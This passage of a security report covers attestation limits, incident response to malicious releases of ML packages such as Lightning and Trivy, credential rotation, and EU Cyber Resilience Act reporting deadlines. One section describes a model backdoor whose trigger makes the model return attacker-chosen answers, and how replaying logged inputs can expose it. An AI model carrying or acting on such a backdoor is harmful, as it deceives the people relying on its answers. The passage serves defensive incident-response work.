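A match shows that the expected code is running, but that code could still be harmful. If the attacker who changed one character of `modeling_resnet.py` did so before the provider built its server image, the provider would measure the altered file, publish the result as the expected value, and pass every later check. If the attacker changed the file after the build, the check would fail. Cohere acknowledges that users still have to trust the code, and publishes it in a form that others can inspect and rebuild.

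The report also does not cover code that arrives after start-up, such as a Python file that an approved program downloads while it runs, unless the program checks that code.

Automatic updates carry the same risk here as in package installation. Tinfoil's router accepts the latest signed release from each model's repository. An attacker who controlled a repository's release workflow, as one did with LiteLLM's in October, could probably get the router to accept a malicious build, though the public log would record it.

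The hardware has limits too. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that puts a device between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that it can extract the keys that sign attestation reports, so an attacker could run a model with no protection and still pass the check. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most outsiders lack but the people who run the data centre have. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) says that NVIDIA's part of the system is proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to examine.

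Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the company's response to these limits. Some of Apple's AI features now run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware and requires evidence from two independent manufacturers for sensitive components. Its devices accept only server software that Apple has approved. These measures make a false report harder to produce, but users still depend on Apple to approve safe code.

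### After a release that steals credentials

On the day of the attack, Lightning's maintainers issued an advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026). It tells anyone who installed version 2.6.2 or 2.6.3 to assume the attacker had access, replace all credentials that might have leaked, rebuild from a clean state, pin version 2.6.1 and review logs.

Before any of this, an organisation has to find the affected machines. This command for Linux and macOS searches for both versions under both of Lightning's package names. It doesn't start Python, so it can't run a malicious startup file.

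```sh
find / -type d \( -name "lightning-2.6.[23].dist-info" \
  -o -name "pytorch_lightning-2.6.[23].dist-info" \) 2>/dev/null
```

A search for the package's folder misses installations that no longer exist. For example, a build container may have installed the package and then shut down, and it may have held the keys for publishing software. Build logs, saved container images, bills of materials and an internal mirror's download records can help identify these installations.

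The malware in Lightning ran only when a program imported the package, so some of these machines will not have run it. Proving that no program imported the package is usually harder than replacing the keys.

Responders should take the affected machines off the network and copy their disks and logs before changing anything. Uninstalling the package isn't enough, because malware can leave other programs running, as the malware in Trivy did.

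The next step is to list every credential that each machine could reach. On a training server, this often includes the model hub token, cloud storage keys, SSH keys, keys for paid AI services and tokens for publishing packages. A full list is safer than one limited to what researchers have seen the malware collect, because their first analysis may be incomplete. The organisation should cancel the old credentials and create new ones on a clean machine, because malware on an infected one could steal the replacements too.

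For Lightning, a clean state means a system image from before 30 April 2026, with packages installed from a lock file that pins 2.6.1. Data can be restored from the old disk, but Python environments, package caches and startup scripts should not be. The machine should be rebuilt even if a scan finds nothing. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* points out that a scanner would have had no reason to flag the malicious Trivy image, because scanners look for known vulnerabilities and the attack did not use any.

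The log review should cover the period from the first installation until the old credentials stopped working, not just until someone removed the package. Reviewers should also look for signs that the attacker used the organisation to reach others. The Lightning malware tried to publish infected packages with stolen tokens, so a victim who maintains packages should check for releases that nobody on the team made. The Trivy malware could upload stolen data to a new repository called `tpcp-docs` in the victim's GitHub account.

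### Cancelling all the credentials at once

Suppose an attacker has copied two keys from a build server, one for publishing packages and one for reading the company's password store. On Monday the company replaces the publishing key and saves the new one in the store, where the attacker reads it using the other stolen key. On Tuesday the company replaces the store key too, but the attacker can still publish packages with the new publishing key.

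This may be what happened at Aqua, where replacing the credentials took a few days, according to GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23*, a copy of the Trivy security advisory. Aqua's own timeline gives a slightly different explanation, that the replacement was incomplete and left some old credentials working. Microsoft (2026) also traces the March attack to access left over from the earlier incident. Cancelling all the credentials at once would prevent the delay, but Aqua would also have needed a complete list of them to avoid missing any.

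Aqua removed the malicious releases within about three hours on 19 March. But the attacker came back, and on 22 March published two more malicious Docker images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

It is safest to cancel every old credential before issuing new ones, even though some services will stop. If the organisation can't let them all stop at once, it should start with the credentials that can read or create others. It also needs to remove any accounts, keys or build workflows that the attacker added, because cancelling the stolen credentials may not affect them. Deleting a leaked key from a file doesn't cancel the key, as LiteLLM's developers discovered in October.

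### Tracing altered models and outputs

If a bad release changed a model's arithmetic, the organisation has to work out which models and answers the code affected, which depends on what the code did. Changing passwords does not correct those models or answers.

| Altered code | What it may have affected | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel or framework layer on a serving machine | Answers produced while it was installed | Reinstall clean code and repeat the important answers |
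| Architecture definition | Those answers, and any weights trained with it | Load the weights with a clean class, test them and repeat the answers |
| Compiler | Every program it compiled, including those still in use after its removal | Recompile, then repeat the answers |
| Loss or other training code | The trained weights and every model derived from them | Retrain from a checkpoint saved before the bad code arrived, then repeat the answers |

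The last row also applies to a kernel or framework layer that a training program used. Derived models include fine-tuned copies, converted files and models trained on text the affected model generated. Derived models may be on machines that never had the bad release.

To trace all this later, the organisation has to keep records beforehand. The manifest described earlier, `approved.sha256`, makes this fairly easy. Its own hash identifies the whole set of model files and packages:

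```sh
sha256sum approved.sha256
```

A team can store that hash with every training run and every batch of answers, along with the time, the model and the type of processor. If a release turns out to be bad, the team can look up which manifests contained it and then find the runs and batches with those hashes. Code that a compiler generates during the run needs its own entry.

Remote services provide some of this information. Cohere includes an attestation certificate with each response. Tinfoil's responses name the server that produced them, and its router lists the release each server is running. A customer who saves only the server's name might not be able to tell later which release it was running, so it helps to save the router's list too.

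Rerunning every request handled while the bad code was installed may not take long. At 200 requests a second, a classifier could repeat 1.2 million in 100 minutes. The team runs the recorded inputs through clean code and examines only the answers that differ from the originals by more than rounding would explain. For a language model, which often chooses words partly at random, the team can instead feed each recorded prompt and answer to the clean model and look for words that the model would almost never have chosen.

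This comparison can reveal backdoors that pre-deployment tests missed. If the attacker used the backdoor, the recorded inputs contain the trigger. In the Get attack, for example, the patient would receive a normal-looking answer, but the attacker would receive one unrelated to the attacker's prompt.

A service that doesn't keep its users' prompts, often for good privacy reasons, can't do this. It has to treat all the answers from that period as suspect and tell the people who relied on them. Even with complete records, correcting an answer doesn't undo its effects, so someone also has to review the pictures a filter approved or the code a programmer merged.

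### Reporting duties in the European Union

Some companies must also report a bad release to the authorities. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting. According to TechTarget, a severe incident can include the introduction of malicious code into a product. A company that sold a program containing a hijacked version of LiteLLM could have to report it. A company that only used LiteLLM internally would not be its manufacturer, though other laws, such as those on personal data, might apply.

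According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer has 24 hours from becoming aware of the problem to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. A final report is due within a month for a severe incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability. If a manufacturer learned at 15:00 on 21 October that its product contained LiteLLM 1.107.0 and judged this to be a severe incident, it would have had until 15:00 on 22 October to send the warning and until 15:00 on 24 October to send the notification.

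These deadlines leave no time to wait for the full story. The Commission's guidance expects manufacturers to add details as they learn more.

Reports go through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and reach both the agency and a national response team. The site opened on 11 September, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027 (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*), but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the reporting duty already covers older products, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems, but they must report any they learn about.

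Many frameworks come from open-source projects with no manufacturer in the usual sense. The Act has a separate category, open-source software stewards, for organisations that support such projects. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says stewards will use the same site once their duties apply. For now, a company that builds a product on an open-source framework can't count on the project to file a report for it.
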